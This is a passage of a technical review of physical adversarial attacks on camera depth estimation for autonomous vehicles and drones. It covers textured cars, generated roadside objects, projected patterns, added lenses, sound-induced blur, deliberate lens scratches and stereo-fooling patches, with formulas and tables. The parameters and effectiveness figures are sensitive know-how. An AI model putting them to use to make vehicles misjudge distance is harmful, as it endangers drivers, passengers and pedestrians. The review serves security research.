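For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues printed the colours and glued them to a 1:30 model of an Audi A2, but they tested the changes in shape only in simulation. In the four views they show, the detector became less confident or mistook the car for an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink. The depth maps also changed, but the researchers do not quantify the change.

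### Objects from an image generator

Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model to design the object. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, a score network estimates which change would make the noisy image more plausible. Chen and colleagues used an existing model that fills in part of a photograph to match a description, such as "a traffic cone", and a vision-language model to suggest an object that suited the place.

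The attack first uses gradients to find up to four regions that strongly influence the target's depth without overlapping it. While the generator fills them in, the attack computes a gradient δ for a loss that aims to double the target's predicted depth. Adding this gradient directly tends to produce visible artefacts. Chen and colleagues instead used

Jδ ≈ s(z) − s(z − δ),

which measures how the score network's output responds to a small step along δ. Changes to which the generator responds strongly, such as a different outline or shading, remain in this quantity, while changes that look like noise mostly drop out. The method needs gradients from the depth network but no retraining of the generator.

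They tested it on 459 KITTI scenes with targets such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The table gives the average relative increase in the target's predicted depth. The first row gives results for the road patch by Liu and colleagues, re-optimised for these scenes.

| Attack | Monodepth2 | Depth Hints | ManyDepth | MonoDEVSNet | Depth Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
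| One object | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Two objects | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Four objects | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Chen and colleagues say that their method outperforms the road patch on every network, but this holds only with two or more objects. A single object was weaker than the patch on three of the five networks. With four objects, the average relative increase in the network's output was 0.46, equivalent to moving a target from 20 m to 29.2 m if the output is proportional to distance.

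The road patch was far less effective here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which placed obstacles directly beyond the patch on a straight road. The new scenes include parked cars and pedestrians at the roadside, and a patch in the lane is badly placed for these.

Two controls on Monodepth2 separate the effects of the objects' location and appearance. Four optimised objects in random places raised the depth by only 0.12, and four ordinary generated objects in the influential regions barely changed it (−0.04). Differences in method may explain why ordinary objects caused errors of many metres in *π-Jack*. *π-Jack* searched for the most damaging position and tilt, allowed the object to cover part of the target, and counted changes in both directions. Chen and colleagues kept the objects off the target and averaged signed changes, so increases and decreases could cancel.

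Chen and colleagues give weak evidence that their objects look realistic. They used CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches a written description. Their objects scored 22.04 to 22.34, and those from three other ways of guiding the generator scored 21.00 to 21.69. But the team describes obvious artefacts in the images from two of those alternatives, so the score hardly separates clean images from flawed ones. It also doesn't measure whether a driver would notice a strange traffic cone, and the team did not ask any people.

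### Wide angles and staged scenes

The physical tests of these four attacks differ widely in scale and in the viewpoints they cover.

| Attack | Viewpoints in simulation | Physical test | Depth change in physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D2Fool | All around the vehicle, 3–15 m | 300 photographs of a 1:24 model | 10.2 m outdoors, 10.7 m indoors |
| *π-Jack* | Street views from a car | 200 scenes with real objects | 10.1 m |
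| *BiTAA* | A fixed set of views around the car | Four views of a 1:30 model | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Street views from a car | One printed object in each of three scenarios | 11%, 18% and 42% |

Only 3D2Fool reports depth errors for a full circle of viewing angles, and those were measured in the simulator. Zheng and colleagues photographed the model car from various angles but report only outdoor and indoor averages. In those averages, a strong effect from the side could hide a weak one from behind, where a following driver would be. The four views in *BiTAA* are also not enough to establish how the effect varies with angle. Both textures still need a test on a full-size car, where seams, reflections and dirt would alter the pattern.

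Cars approach a roadside object from a predictable direction, so it is less important for the attack to work from all sides. However, it must keep working as they approach. *π-Jack* kept the median error above 10 m when the object's direction from the camera differed by up to 3 degrees from the best one, and when the image was captured up to two frames earlier or later (5 m of travel at 25 m/s and ten frames per second). The effect was fairly steady when the object was 5 to 20 m from the camera but could fall to about 3 m at 40 m.

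Chen and colleagues tested three printed objects: a manhole cover near a cyclist, a traffic cone near a pedestrian and a pile of leaves near a vehicle. The prints raised Monodepth2's predicted depth by 18%, 42% and 11%, compared with 21%, 55% and 14% for the digital versions. A manhole cover is flat, but a flat print of a cone looks narrower from the side, as a patch does. Chen and colleagues did not test how far the camera could move in these scenarios before the effect disappeared.

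## Projected light and altered camera optics

A projector can change how an object looks without anyone touching it. Any camera that views the lit surface records the projected light, and the effect ends when the projector is switched off. An altered lens can change how every object looks to one camera, and the alteration travels with the vehicle that carries the camera.

Some changes to a camera affect every image. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a translucent sticker on a lens. Its dots appeared as faint, blurry spots in the picture, and an image classifier misclassified a keyboard as a computer mouse from most viewpoints. Other changes, such as a scratch that has no visible effect until a bright light shines on it, matter only under certain conditions.

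Attackers can also shine light directly into the camera. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used lens flare and automatic exposure to project patterns into cameras, but they attacked image classifiers, not depth networks. Light aimed at both cameras of a stereo pair can create false disparities, and a projected picture of a pedestrian or road sign can trigger a false detection. The attack below instead lights up a real object so that it disappears from the depth map.

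### Trying patterns on the real scene

The brightness that a camera records from a surface is roughly

I = ρ(A + P),

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, A is the light already falling on it, and P is the light from the projector. P cannot be negative, so a projector can brighten a surface but never darken it, and a black surface with a small ρ hardly changes. Ambient light also matters. A projector that adds 500 lux doubles the light on a surface in a typical office, but adds only 1% outdoors at 50,000 lux.

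The effects of the projector, the surface, the room light and the camera are hard to simulate. An earlier attack by Daimo and Ono used patterns designed with computer graphics, which worked less well on real objects than in simulation. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected every candidate pattern onto the real scene and photographed the result. Each photograph already includes these effects, so the attacker doesn't need to model them.

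The search looks for the pattern δ that minimises

Σ |d(δ) − d_target|

over the object's surface, where d(δ) is the predicted depth under that pattern and d_target comes from the same scene without the object. In each round, the program draws about 30 patterns from a normal distribution, projects them one at a time, photographs the scene and runs the depth network on each photograph. It then shifts the distribution towards the patterns with the lowest scores and adjusts how widely it samples. This evolutionary search is a black-box attack.

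The searches ran for 800 to 1,700 rounds, or 24,000 to 54,400 photographs. At one second per photograph, a search would take about 7 to 15 hours. The object and the camera would have to stay still throughout, and the attacker would need access to the depth output.

Kusakabe and colleagues tested their attacks on a 1:12 scale model of an indoor scene, starting with a 2016 network trained on NYU-v2. A pattern designed in simulation made the right half of a locker vanish from the simulated depth map but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the scale model. A pattern found through trials on the scale model worked about as well there as the first pattern had in simulation. The same method made the left half of a gas stove vanish, and nearly all of a sofa except an armrest that received no projected light.

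They also attacked the small version of Depth Anything V2, a much newer network. Its predicted depth for most of the locker moved back to the wall, although the edges stayed in place. To measure this, they averaged

|d_attacked − d_wall| / |d_original − d_wall|

over the locker's surface. The result is 1 if the locker is fully present and 0 if it has merged with the wall. The attack lowered it to 0.312, but this ratio does not give the error in metres.

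None of the experiments compared the optimised patterns with plain white light of the same brightness. The simulated pattern had only a weak effect in the real scene, which is a partial control because it shows that not every projected pattern causes large errors. The patterns are easy to see, which Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. They also optimised each pattern for one object and one fixed camera, so the results do not show whether a pattern would keep working as a robot or car approached.

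### A lens that resizes part of the image

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, placed an additional lens a few centimetres in front of a camera. A concave lens generally makes objects smaller in the image, so they should seem farther away, while a convex lens makes them larger and should bring them nearer. For a distant object, the standard formula for two thin lenses gives

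Z′/Z ≈ 1 − (b − c)/F.

Here Z is the true distance, Z′ is the distance implied by the object's new size, b is the gap between the lenses, c is the camera's focal length, and F is the focal length of the added lens, which is negative for a concave lens. With F = −20 cm, b = 12 cm and c = 2.6 cm, the ratio Z′/Z is 1.47, so a car 12 m away should appear at about 17.6 m.

If the added lens covers the whole view, it changes an object's size and how far below the horizon it appears by the same factor. Both cues then give the same wrong distance, as if the camera had a different focal length. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by cropping and enlarging whole KITTI images. Monodepth2's estimate of the distance to a vehicle fell from 21.1 m to 16.4 m at a cropping ratio of 0.8, and to 14.0 m at 0.6. Scaling the distance in proportion to the cropping ratio would give 16.9 m and 12.6 m.

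A smaller lens changes only part of the view, so the two cues no longer imply the same distance. The table compares Monodepth2's estimates in simulation with the distance implied by each cue. The last two columns are calculated assuming that the lens is centred on the car and that the car is as tall as the camera's mounting height.

| Change in size | Before (m) | After (m) | Implied by size (m) | Implied by contact point (m) |
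|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24.66 | 17.29 | 12.33 | 16.44 |
| 3× | 24.66 | 11.37 | 8.22 | 12.33 |
| 0.8× | 13.97 | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.52 |
| 0.6× | 13.97 | 14.78 | 23.28 | 17.46 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the attack's effect to the change in apparent size. In all four cases, however, the estimate was closer to the distance implied by the ground contact point, the cue that van Dijk and de Croon found MonoDepth relies on more. This would help explain why shrinking the car to 0.6 times its size changed its estimated distance by less than 1 m.

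In the physical tests, Zhou and colleagues used cameras on a test vehicle and a phone, with a car 6, 9 or 12 m away. The next table gives Monodepth2's estimates in metres for the strongest concave lens at the largest gap they tested.

| True distance | Expected with lens | Vehicle camera, without → with lens | Phone, without → with lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.78 | 6.50 → 5.13 | 6.89 → 6.89 |
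| 9 | 13.19 | 8.60 → 10.56 | 9.94 → 13.62 |
| 12 | 17.60 | 11.67 → 12.26 | 12.67 → 16.73 |

The lens increased the phone's estimates by about 4 m at the two longer distances but had no effect at 6 m. The changes were smaller on the vehicle camera, and at 6 m the car appeared nearer instead of farther away.

Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure deviation from the depth their formula predicts, so a low rate means the attack worked as calculated, whatever the size of the shift. Even a lens with almost no effect can have a low error rate. In one concave setting, the formula gave 8.89 m for a car at 9 m.

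The convex figure is harder to interpret because it relies on a formula with a sign error. A convex lens directs the light towards an image behind the camera lens, but the formula places that image in front, which turns b − c into b + c. In one setting, the incorrect formula gives an expected depth of 8.1 m for a car at 12 m, whereas the standard formula gives 11.2 m. Monodepth2 estimated 12.1 m on the vehicle camera and 12.2 m on the phone, so much of the reported error in that setting comes from the wrong expected depth.

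The lens also puts part of the image out of focus. Some convex lenses blurred the image so much that an object detector no longer found the car, and Zhou and colleagues left those cases out of the average. In simulations that included blur, they chose the most damaging of nine lens strengths. The best convex lenses changed the car's predicted disparity by 30% to 44%, depending on the network, compared with 3% to 16% for the best concave lenses. Convex lenses therefore seem more effective in simulation, but only at making a car appear too near.

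### Blur caused by sound

An attacker can use sound to blur an image without altering the scene or the lens. Many cameras contain motion sensors and a stabiliser that shifts the lens, the image sensor or the digital image to cancel out shaking. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound at the resonant frequency of the tiny moving parts in these motion sensors. The sensors then register motion while the camera is still, and the stabiliser blurs the image by correcting for that motion. The blur grows with exposure time. For example, a false rotation rate ω during an exposure of length T smears the image through an angle ωT.

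In tests with a phone in a moving vehicle, Ji and colleagues hid objects from a detector in 98.3% of attempts, created false objects in 43.7% and changed an object's label in 43.1%. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, found a smaller effect on a webcam without a stabiliser. Low, mostly audible frequencies vibrated the camera itself and reduced the detection rate by nearly 10%. They mounted the camera directly on the loudspeaker, so the result does not show that the attack works from a distance.

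Neither experiment measured depth. Motion blur could disrupt depth estimates by weakening the edge where an object meets the road, but it could affect depth networks very differently from how it affects detectors.

### Streaks from a scratched lens

A scratch on a lens or its transparent cover scatters some of the light from a bright, compact source. The scratch is too close to be in focus, so the scattered light appears as a long, soft streak. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the right scratch could place such a streak near a vehicle and shift the vehicle's estimated distance. They call the attack SLASH. At night the light usually comes from headlights, and by day it comes from sunlight reflected off the bodywork or windscreen.

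They described each scratch by its angle and its offset from the centre of the cover. The position of the streak also depends on the light source. If r is the light's position in the image, q is a point on the projected line of the scratch, and s is a unit vector along that line, the centre of the streak is

c = q + ((r − q) · s)s.

This is the point on the line nearest to the light. The streak therefore moves with a car's headlights as they cross the image, although the scratch stays the same. In the simulation, the streak also fades as the light moves away from the line.

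An evolutionary search chose four parameters, the angle and offset of each of two scratches. It minimised or maximised the target's average predicted depth over a sequence of frames, because a scratch cannot be adjusted between frames. The search used a depth model's outputs but not its gradients. Unlike a projector, a scratch does not require an attacker nearby once the car is in use.

He and colleagues tested the attack on 33 nuScenes scenes with 892 frames, 507 by day and 385 at night. They marked the bright spots on each target vehicle by hand and rendered the streaks digitally. The three depth models were Monodepth2, DCPI-Depth and md4all, which is designed for difficult conditions such as darkness.

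Each figure below is a percentage of the distance measured by LiDAR. The clean column gives the model's error without scratches, and the other columns give the change the scratches caused.

| Model | Time | Clean error | Random scratches | Aimed closer | Aimed farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Day | +9.6 | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| Monodepth2 | Night | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
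| md4all | Day | +6.6 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all | Night | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.4 | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The largest shifts were 32% closer and 36% farther, both at night. These are changes in the estimate, not final errors. For a car 20 m away, md4all's average clean error at night corresponds to an estimate of 22.8 m. The average shift in the closer direction lowers it to 16.3 m, 18.5% below the true distance. Monodepth2's night-time estimate would end up lower, falling from 17.8 m to 11.9 m, because it already underestimated the distance.

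Random scratches caused a smaller average shift than optimised ones in every row, but the gap was sometimes narrow. On Monodepth2 at night, the random average was −7.8%, compared with +8.5% for scratches optimised to make the scene look farther away. Each random figure is an average over many patterns, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel, and a particular accidental scratch could cause a larger error than the average.

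An attacker would have to make the scratch before the car encountered its target, so He and colleagues also tested the scratches on vehicles and scenes that they had not used in the optimisation. They grouped targets by distance and direction from the camera, then optimised on some scenes in each group and tested on others. The scratches retained between 24% and 92% of their effect. The 92% comes from a small shift on DCPI-Depth, which shrank from −6.9% to −6.3%. On md4all, a larger shift in the farther direction at night shrank only from 31.2% to 28.2%, but the daytime shift in the closer direction shrank from −15.4% to −3.6%.

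Scratches optimised for one network also affected others, but the attacker largely lost control over the direction of the depth error. In the strongest transfers, DCPI-Depth's estimates moved farther away and those of Monodepth2 and md4all moved closer, whichever depth network the scratches were optimised for. For example, a scratch designed for DCPI-Depth shifted md4all's estimates by −23.7%.

The attack was weaker on three detectors that estimate an object's distance along with its position and size. Their average shifts stayed below 9%, possibly because they rely on the typical size of a car as well as the local image. By day, the scratches also made the detectors miss 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had found in the clean images.

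### Real scratches and a second camera as the reference

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two synchronised cameras about 3 cm apart, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one. They had no LiDAR measurement for each outdoor frame, so they used the depth predicted from the clean camera as the reference. This comparison separates the effect of the scratch from errors the model makes anyway, but does not show how far either estimate was from the true distance.

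A white SUV drove towards the stationary cameras. The attack was strongest when the clean camera's estimate was between about 15 and 30 m. In the strongest daytime case, md4all predicted that the SUV was about 20 m away using the clean camera's image and about 26 m away using the scratched camera's image.

The two cameras captured slightly different images, so He and colleagues also recorded with clean covers on both. By day, the two cameras' estimates differed by at most about 1.5%. At night, the camera used with the scratched cover gave estimates 3.3% lower with md4all and 5.7% lower with the detector OVM3D, probably because headlights cause slightly different flare in each lens. These offsets were smaller than the main shifts, but they make small night-time effects uncertain.

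Another control used the scratched cover at night with the vehicle's lights off. The average difference was only +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D, so the scratch had little effect without a bright source. He and colleagues did not test a real random scratch with the lights on, but scratches designed to shift depth estimates closer or farther each moved OVM3D's daytime estimate in the intended direction, which suggests that their design mattered, not just the damage.

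The effect also depended on the angle of the light. With the vehicle parked, OVM3D's estimate shifted by up to −10.7% by day and +16.9% at night. At many other daytime angles, the shift was close to normal variation. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the detector lost the vehicle in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it lost the vehicle in every frame from both cameras.

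These tests used one target vehicle and cameras on a tripod. He and colleagues did not test a camera behind a windscreen, where the glass is farther from the lens and the streak would have a different shape. Many other lights in view could also defeat the attack, because their streaks could cover the target and hide the attacker's streak.

### Access, persistence and visibility

| Attack | Access needed | Duration | Visibility | Dependence on lighting |
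|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pattern | Line of sight to the object, and depth maps during the search | While the projector is on | Obvious pattern on the object | Works best in dim surroundings |
| Added lens | Physical access to the camera | Until someone removes it | Device on the camera, often with blur in the image | No special light source |
| Sound | A loudspeaker close enough to affect the camera | While the sound plays | Blurred images, and sometimes audible sound | Longer exposures increase the blur |
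| Scratch | Brief physical access to the lens or cover | Until someone replaces the damaged part | Looks like wear, and the streak looks like flare | Needs a compact bright source near the target |

The scratch is the hardest of these to recognise as an attack, because an inspection by day might find only a worn cover and normal images. However, the attacker cannot control when it takes effect. An added lens works in ordinary light, so it changes images all the time and the vehicle's operator has more chances to notice it.

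He and colleagues report a shift of about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night from their physical scratches, compared with 2.7 m for the added lens. They treat this only as an order-of-magnitude comparison, because the cameras, networks and averaging methods differed. The scratch figures also come from conditions in which a bright light triggered a streak, so they do not indicate the average error over an ordinary drive.

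## Stereo cameras

A stereo system has two cameras a known distance apart, so it can measure depth instead of inferring it from the size and position of familiar objects. A misleading pattern on a car therefore does no harm unless it makes the system match points in one image to the wrong points in the other.

Suppose two cameras point in the same direction and sit side by side, separated by a baseline B. A point at distance Z, offset sideways by X from the left camera, appears at x_L = fX/Z in the left image and at x_R = f(X − B)/Z in the right one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the disparity, d = fB/Z, and so

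Z = fB/d.

The sideways position cancels out, and the formula does not contain the object's size or the camera's height above the road. Software first aligns the two images so that each point lies in the same row in both, and the matching program only has to search along that row.

With f = 720 pixels and B = 0.54 m, roughly the values for KITTI, fB is 388.8. A car 20 m away has a disparity of 19.44 pixels. If the program matches it one pixel short, at 18.44, the estimate becomes about 21.1 m. At 60 m the disparity is only 6.48 pixels, and the same error gives about 70.9 m. In the earlier example, a one-pixel error in the ground contact point would move the 20 m estimate by only about 0.4 m, so stereo is less precise per pixel than that cue. But stereo does not require a flat road, a level camera or a familiar object.

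### How a wrong match can look best

Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, divide the work of a typical stereo network into four stages. The network computes features for both images, scores how well each pixel matches at every candidate disparity, and smooths these scores using neighbouring pixels. It then turns the scores into probabilities P(d) and outputs their average,

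Σ d · P(d).

Averaging disparities can give the wrong depth when two matches look equally good. If a network assigns a probability of one half to a disparity of 20 pixels (19.4 m) and one half to 4 pixels (97.2 m), it outputs 12 pixels, or 32.4 m, where there may be no surface.

Repeated patterns can create such ties. If a pattern facing the cameras repeats every p metres, a match that is off by n repeats looks as good as the true one. Each repeat spans fp/Z pixels, so the false distance is

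Z′ = ZB/(B − np).

For an object 10 m away and a pattern that repeats every 0.1 m, the false distances are 12.3 m, 15.9 m, 22.5 m and so on. Matches shifted the other way give distances that are too short. The true match fits as well as the false ones, and the edges of the pattern can help the network find it.

A blank wall is ambiguous in stereo because nearly every disparity fits. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) point out in *Stereopagnosia* that stereo needs no learning where a surface has distinctive texture, looks the same from both positions and is visible to both cameras. Learning helps in the remaining areas, where the network fills in depth using patterns learned from other scenes. But the same weights process the whole image, so an attacker may be able to make these learned patterns outweigh a good match.

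### Small changes to both images

Wong and colleagues used a bounded gradient attack like those described earlier, but computed a separate perturbation for each image of the pair. In *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) found a fixed pair of patterns that worked on many scenes. They optimised one 64 × 64 pixel tile for the left image and another for the right, then repeated each tile across its image. Repetition kept the pattern from depending on the usual layout of a street, with the road below and the sky above.

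The table gives the percentage of pixels with a wrong disparity on KITTI when attacks change no colour value by more than 0.02. A disparity counts as wrong if it is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%.

| Network | No attack | Separate attack per pair, one step | Separate attack per pair, many steps | Universal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.3–1.5 | 42 | 87 | 48 |
| DeepPruner | 1.2–1.3 | 60 | 100 | 53 |
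| PSMNet | 3.3–4.3 | 97 | 100 | 88 |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The one-step attack with a bound of 0.002 mostly damaged disparity estimates in areas with little texture. The many-step attack with a bound of 0.02 also changed the estimates on well-textured surfaces, where the images contained enough information for a correct match.

The universal tiles caused less error on cars (17%) and trucks (14%), the objects that matter most on a road, than on sky (73%) and vegetation (59%). They also made scenes look nearer, moving the most common disparity from about 2 pixels to about 50. Tiles optimised for AANet transferred well, raising the error to 53% on DeepPruner and 62% on PSMNet.

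The network's design affected its error under attack. PSMNet stacks the features of the two images and relies on later layers to relate them, while DeepPruner and AANet compare the features directly. Berger and colleagues added direct comparison to PSMNet, along with deformable convolutions, which can adjust where they sample. Tiles optimised against the new design caused an error of 39%, compared with 88% for the original. Fine-tuning the original PSMNet on attacked images reduced the error to 36%, also against newly optimised tiles.

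Both attacks give each camera a different pattern, which an ordinary painted surface cannot do. Berger and colleagues suggest placing their pattern over the lens as a filter. A separate filter on each lens could deliver different patterns, but a filter that close would be out of focus, which would probably blur away the fine detail of a 64-pixel tile.

### Light that looks different to each camera

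Projectors can show the two cameras different things without any access to the images. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, aimed one projector at each camera of a stereo pair. Each camera saw its own projector as the brighter of the two, and the matching program paired the two bright spots even though they came from different places. If the projectors are a distance s apart and their beams cross on the way to the cameras, the false distance is

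Z′ = ZB/(B + s).

With cameras 0.12 m apart, the lights from two projectors 1 m apart and 10 m away would look like an obstacle about 1.1 m away. Another version of the attack used matching spots of lens flare.

Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. With the projectors 5 m from the drone and the beams crossed, the drone falsely detected an obstacle 0.5 m away at night, as the formula predicts, and between 0.5 m and 2 m away by day. The attack produced false distance readings from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day, and it could stop the drone in flight or make it move sideways. The daytime tests were run at 4,000 lux, far dimmer than direct sunlight.

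### Printed patterns seen by both cameras

Both cameras see nearly the same colours on a printed patch, so an attacker cannot choose the two images separately. Liu and colleagues measured how much this limits patches whose pixels are optimised individually. They attacked nine stereo networks, targeting each of the four stages in turn and placing the patch at matching positions in both images. Most patches worked on the network they were made for but hardly transferred to others. When the attack targeted the first stage, 61 of the 72 pairings of one network with another had errors in less than 10% of the patch's area. All 72 did when it targeted either of the last two stages.

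In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that simply repeating a texture had almost no effect on RAFT-Stereo, which estimated that a patch 7 m away was at 7.1 m. Adding a grid of regular gaps between the repeats raised the estimate to 14.1 m. They then optimised the texture and the gaps together, aiming for zero disparity, which corresponds to infinite distance. One part of the loss pushed each pixel towards black or white, and another merged neighbouring pixels into solid areas.

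The resulting patch measured 0.891 m × 1.26 m, the size of nine A3 sheets. Xing and colleagues used the calibration data of both cameras to place it in KITTI images at a distance of 5 m, so its position and perspective were physically consistent. The average disparity error was 66.0 pixels on RAFT-Stereo and 69.3 on STTR, a transformer-based network. The true disparity at 5 m is about 78 pixels, so these errors correspond to depth estimates of roughly 33 m and 46 m. When they pasted Berger and colleagues' pattern as a patch, the errors were only 3.6 and 1.3 pixels.

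Xing and colleagues give no such figures for the printed patch. They photographed it with a phone, moved about 30 cm between the left and right images, and also tested an Intel RealSense D435i depth camera at several angles and distances. The example depth maps show the patch receding in both tests. The effect was weaker in the phone tests than in the digital ones, and they attribute this to lighting and imprecise photography.

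### Searching over kinds of pattern

Liu and colleagues also developed PatchHunter, which chooses among options for nine properties, including shape, holes, repetition, colour, texture and blur, and never adjusts individual pixels. The options allow about 44,000 patterns. A small policy network proposes a pattern, the program pastes it into KITTI image pairs, and the reward is the share of the patch where the stereo network's disparity is wrong. After 800 proposals, the program keeps the best pattern. The search needs the stereo network's outputs but not its weights.

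The best patterns caused errors in 62% to 90% of the patch's area, depending on the network. Most had dense holes and repeated blocks, and nearly all had sharp edges. They also transferred much better than the pixel-optimised patches, causing errors over more than half the patch in 60% of the pairings and over at least 10% of it in every pairing. However, these patches were large, covering about 9.4% of the image.

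For a physical test, Liu and colleagues drove a small unmanned vehicle with cameras 0.3 m apart towards two printed patches. One was made with the PatchHunter method, and the other was a pixel-optimised patch strengthened with repetition. They tested two recent networks, Mocha and Monster. The table gives the average share of each patch with a wrong disparity.

| Distance | PatchHunter pattern | Pixel-optimised pattern |
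|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |

The PatchHunter pattern still caused errors across 55% to 57% of its area when turned by 45 degrees, and across about 40% in shade or direct noon sun. The researchers had no laser scanner to provide reference depths, so they filled in the patches in the images with plain, distinctive colours and used each network's own estimate for the edited images as the reference.

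These percentages don't measure how dangerous the errors were. If the cameras had a focal length of 720 pixels, the threshold for counting a distance estimate as wrong would be less than 3.2 m for a patch 3 m away and about 10.3 m for one 9 m away. The measure also counts overestimates and underestimates together, and it covers only the patch, not an object behind or beside it.

Holes are physically consistent too, since each camera sees a slightly different part of the background through them. The pattern found for Monster was plain white with a dense grid of holes, like a garden lattice, so an ordinary fence might cause similar errors. Example results on three older matching algorithms that don't use learning suggest that the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

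### A texture over the whole vehicle

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, extends the attack to a vehicle's whole surface. The method finds a car's position and orientation in a KITTI image pair, then renders a textured model of the car separately from the position of each camera. It aims to merge the car with its surroundings by matching the average depth of its upper and lower parts to the background beside each:

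(mean D_upper − mean B_upper)² + (mean D_lower − mean B_lower)².

Here D is the predicted depth on the car and B is the predicted depth just outside its outline. Splitting the car accounts for the road near its wheels being much closer than the scene behind its roof.

The attack worked on PSMNet, GA-Net, RAFT-Stereo, CREStereo and AnyStereo in the CARLA simulator. The main measure is the share of the car's pixels whose predicted depth differs from the background's by more than 20 units. This share fell from 57–79% with ordinary paint to 6–8% with the optimised texture, while random colours left it at 58–79%. Even with ordinary paint, 21–43% of the car's pixels were within 20 units of the background depth. On RAFT-Stereo, the share fell by 70 percentage points, but the predicted depth changed for only 57% of the car's pixels, so the predicted depth of the background may have shifted too.

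An ablation test gives the clearest evidence that geometry constrains the attacker. When the researchers reused the left camera's view for the right one, the texture left 67% of the car standing out and changed the estimated depth of 2% of its pixels. When they rendered the texture correctly for both cameras, 6% of the car stood out and the estimated depth changed for 57% of its pixels. A texture optimised on PSMNet also transferred to other networks, leaving 9% of the car standing out on GA-Net and 13% on RAFT-Stereo.

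For the printed test, the team covered a 1:30 model car in the texture and took 300 image pairs with two phones. Across changes in light, angle and distance, 7% to 10% of the car stood out, compared with 40% to 56% for an ordinary model. At 1:30 scale, KITTI's camera spacing shrinks to 1.8 cm. Two phones side by side can hardly reproduce that, so the geometry probably differed from that of a real car. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* does not give the error in metres.

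### Which single-camera attacks should fail

There is little direct evidence on whether attacks designed for single-camera networks also work against stereo. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* shows a simulated car covered in one such attack, the 3D2Fool texture, and reports that the texture fails against stereo, but gives no numbers for the comparison. Most stereo methods estimated the depth of Yao and colleagues' pictures and screens far more accurately than single-image models did, but these were ordinary illusions, not optimised attacks.

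The rest of this paragraph is inferred from the geometry. Rust-like stickers, road patches and misplaced poles or flags should mostly fail against stereo when the object is close and has enough texture of its own, because they change the cues around the object but not its true disparity. A pattern projected onto a surface should fail too, and may even help stereo matching by adding texture to a blank wall. Stereo offers less protection at long range, where a one-pixel error moves the estimate by many metres. Some newer networks, such as Monster, also combine matching with a single-image depth estimate, and these attacks might affect them through that estimate.

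Attacks on the lens can produce images that misrepresent the geometry of the scene. If identical lenses enlarge both images by a factor m, every disparity also grows by m and every estimated distance shrinks from Z to Z/m. The two views remain fully consistent with each other, so matching cannot reveal the change. A lens on only the left camera would change the disparity by (m − 1)x_L, where x_L is the object's horizontal position relative to the centre of the left image. For a car 20 m away and 100 pixels right of centre, a 10% enlargement would add 10 pixels of disparity and reduce the estimated distance to about 13 m. It would also move most points into different rows, which could make matching fail and might alert the system to a fault.

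## Visual odometry and mapping

A moving camera can measure distance much as a stereo pair does, by comparing views from two positions. Calibration gives the spacing of a stereo pair, but with a moving camera the software has to work out from the images how far the camera travelled and how it turned. Visual odometry does this for each pair of frames and adds up the results, so an attacker can produce a large error in the final position by causing a small error in every frame.

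### From matched points to a route

Most systems start from correspondences, which are pairs of image positions that show the same physical point in two frames. A feature-based system such as ORB-SLAM3 looks for corners and other distinctive spots, describes the pixels around each one with a short code, and pairs the codes that match best. A pose network takes two frames and outputs six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation, without explicit matching.

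Some matches are wrong, so feature-based systems usually filter them with RANSAC. This method repeatedly draws a few matches at random, computes the camera motion they imply, and counts how many other matches fit that motion. It keeps the motion that fits the most matches. With five matches per draw, if 70% of all matches are correct, 25 draws give a 99% chance that at least one draw contains no errors. If only 30% are correct, the same chance requires about 1,900 draws. Scattered mismatches rarely imply the same motion, so RANSAC filters them out, but it can choose the wrong motion when a large group of wrong matches all imply it.

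The system then chains the estimates. If the matrix δₜ combines the rotation and translation between frames t and t + 1, the camera's pose after L steps is

δ₀ · δ₁ · … · δ_{L−1}.

The estimated direction of each translation depends on all the rotations before it, so one early heading error rotates the rest of the estimated route. SLAM systems add two corrections. The first adjusts many camera positions and map points together to fit the images better. The second, called loop closure, recognises places the camera has visited before. Each match shows that two distant parts of the route should meet, so the system can remove much of the error between them.

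### Drift

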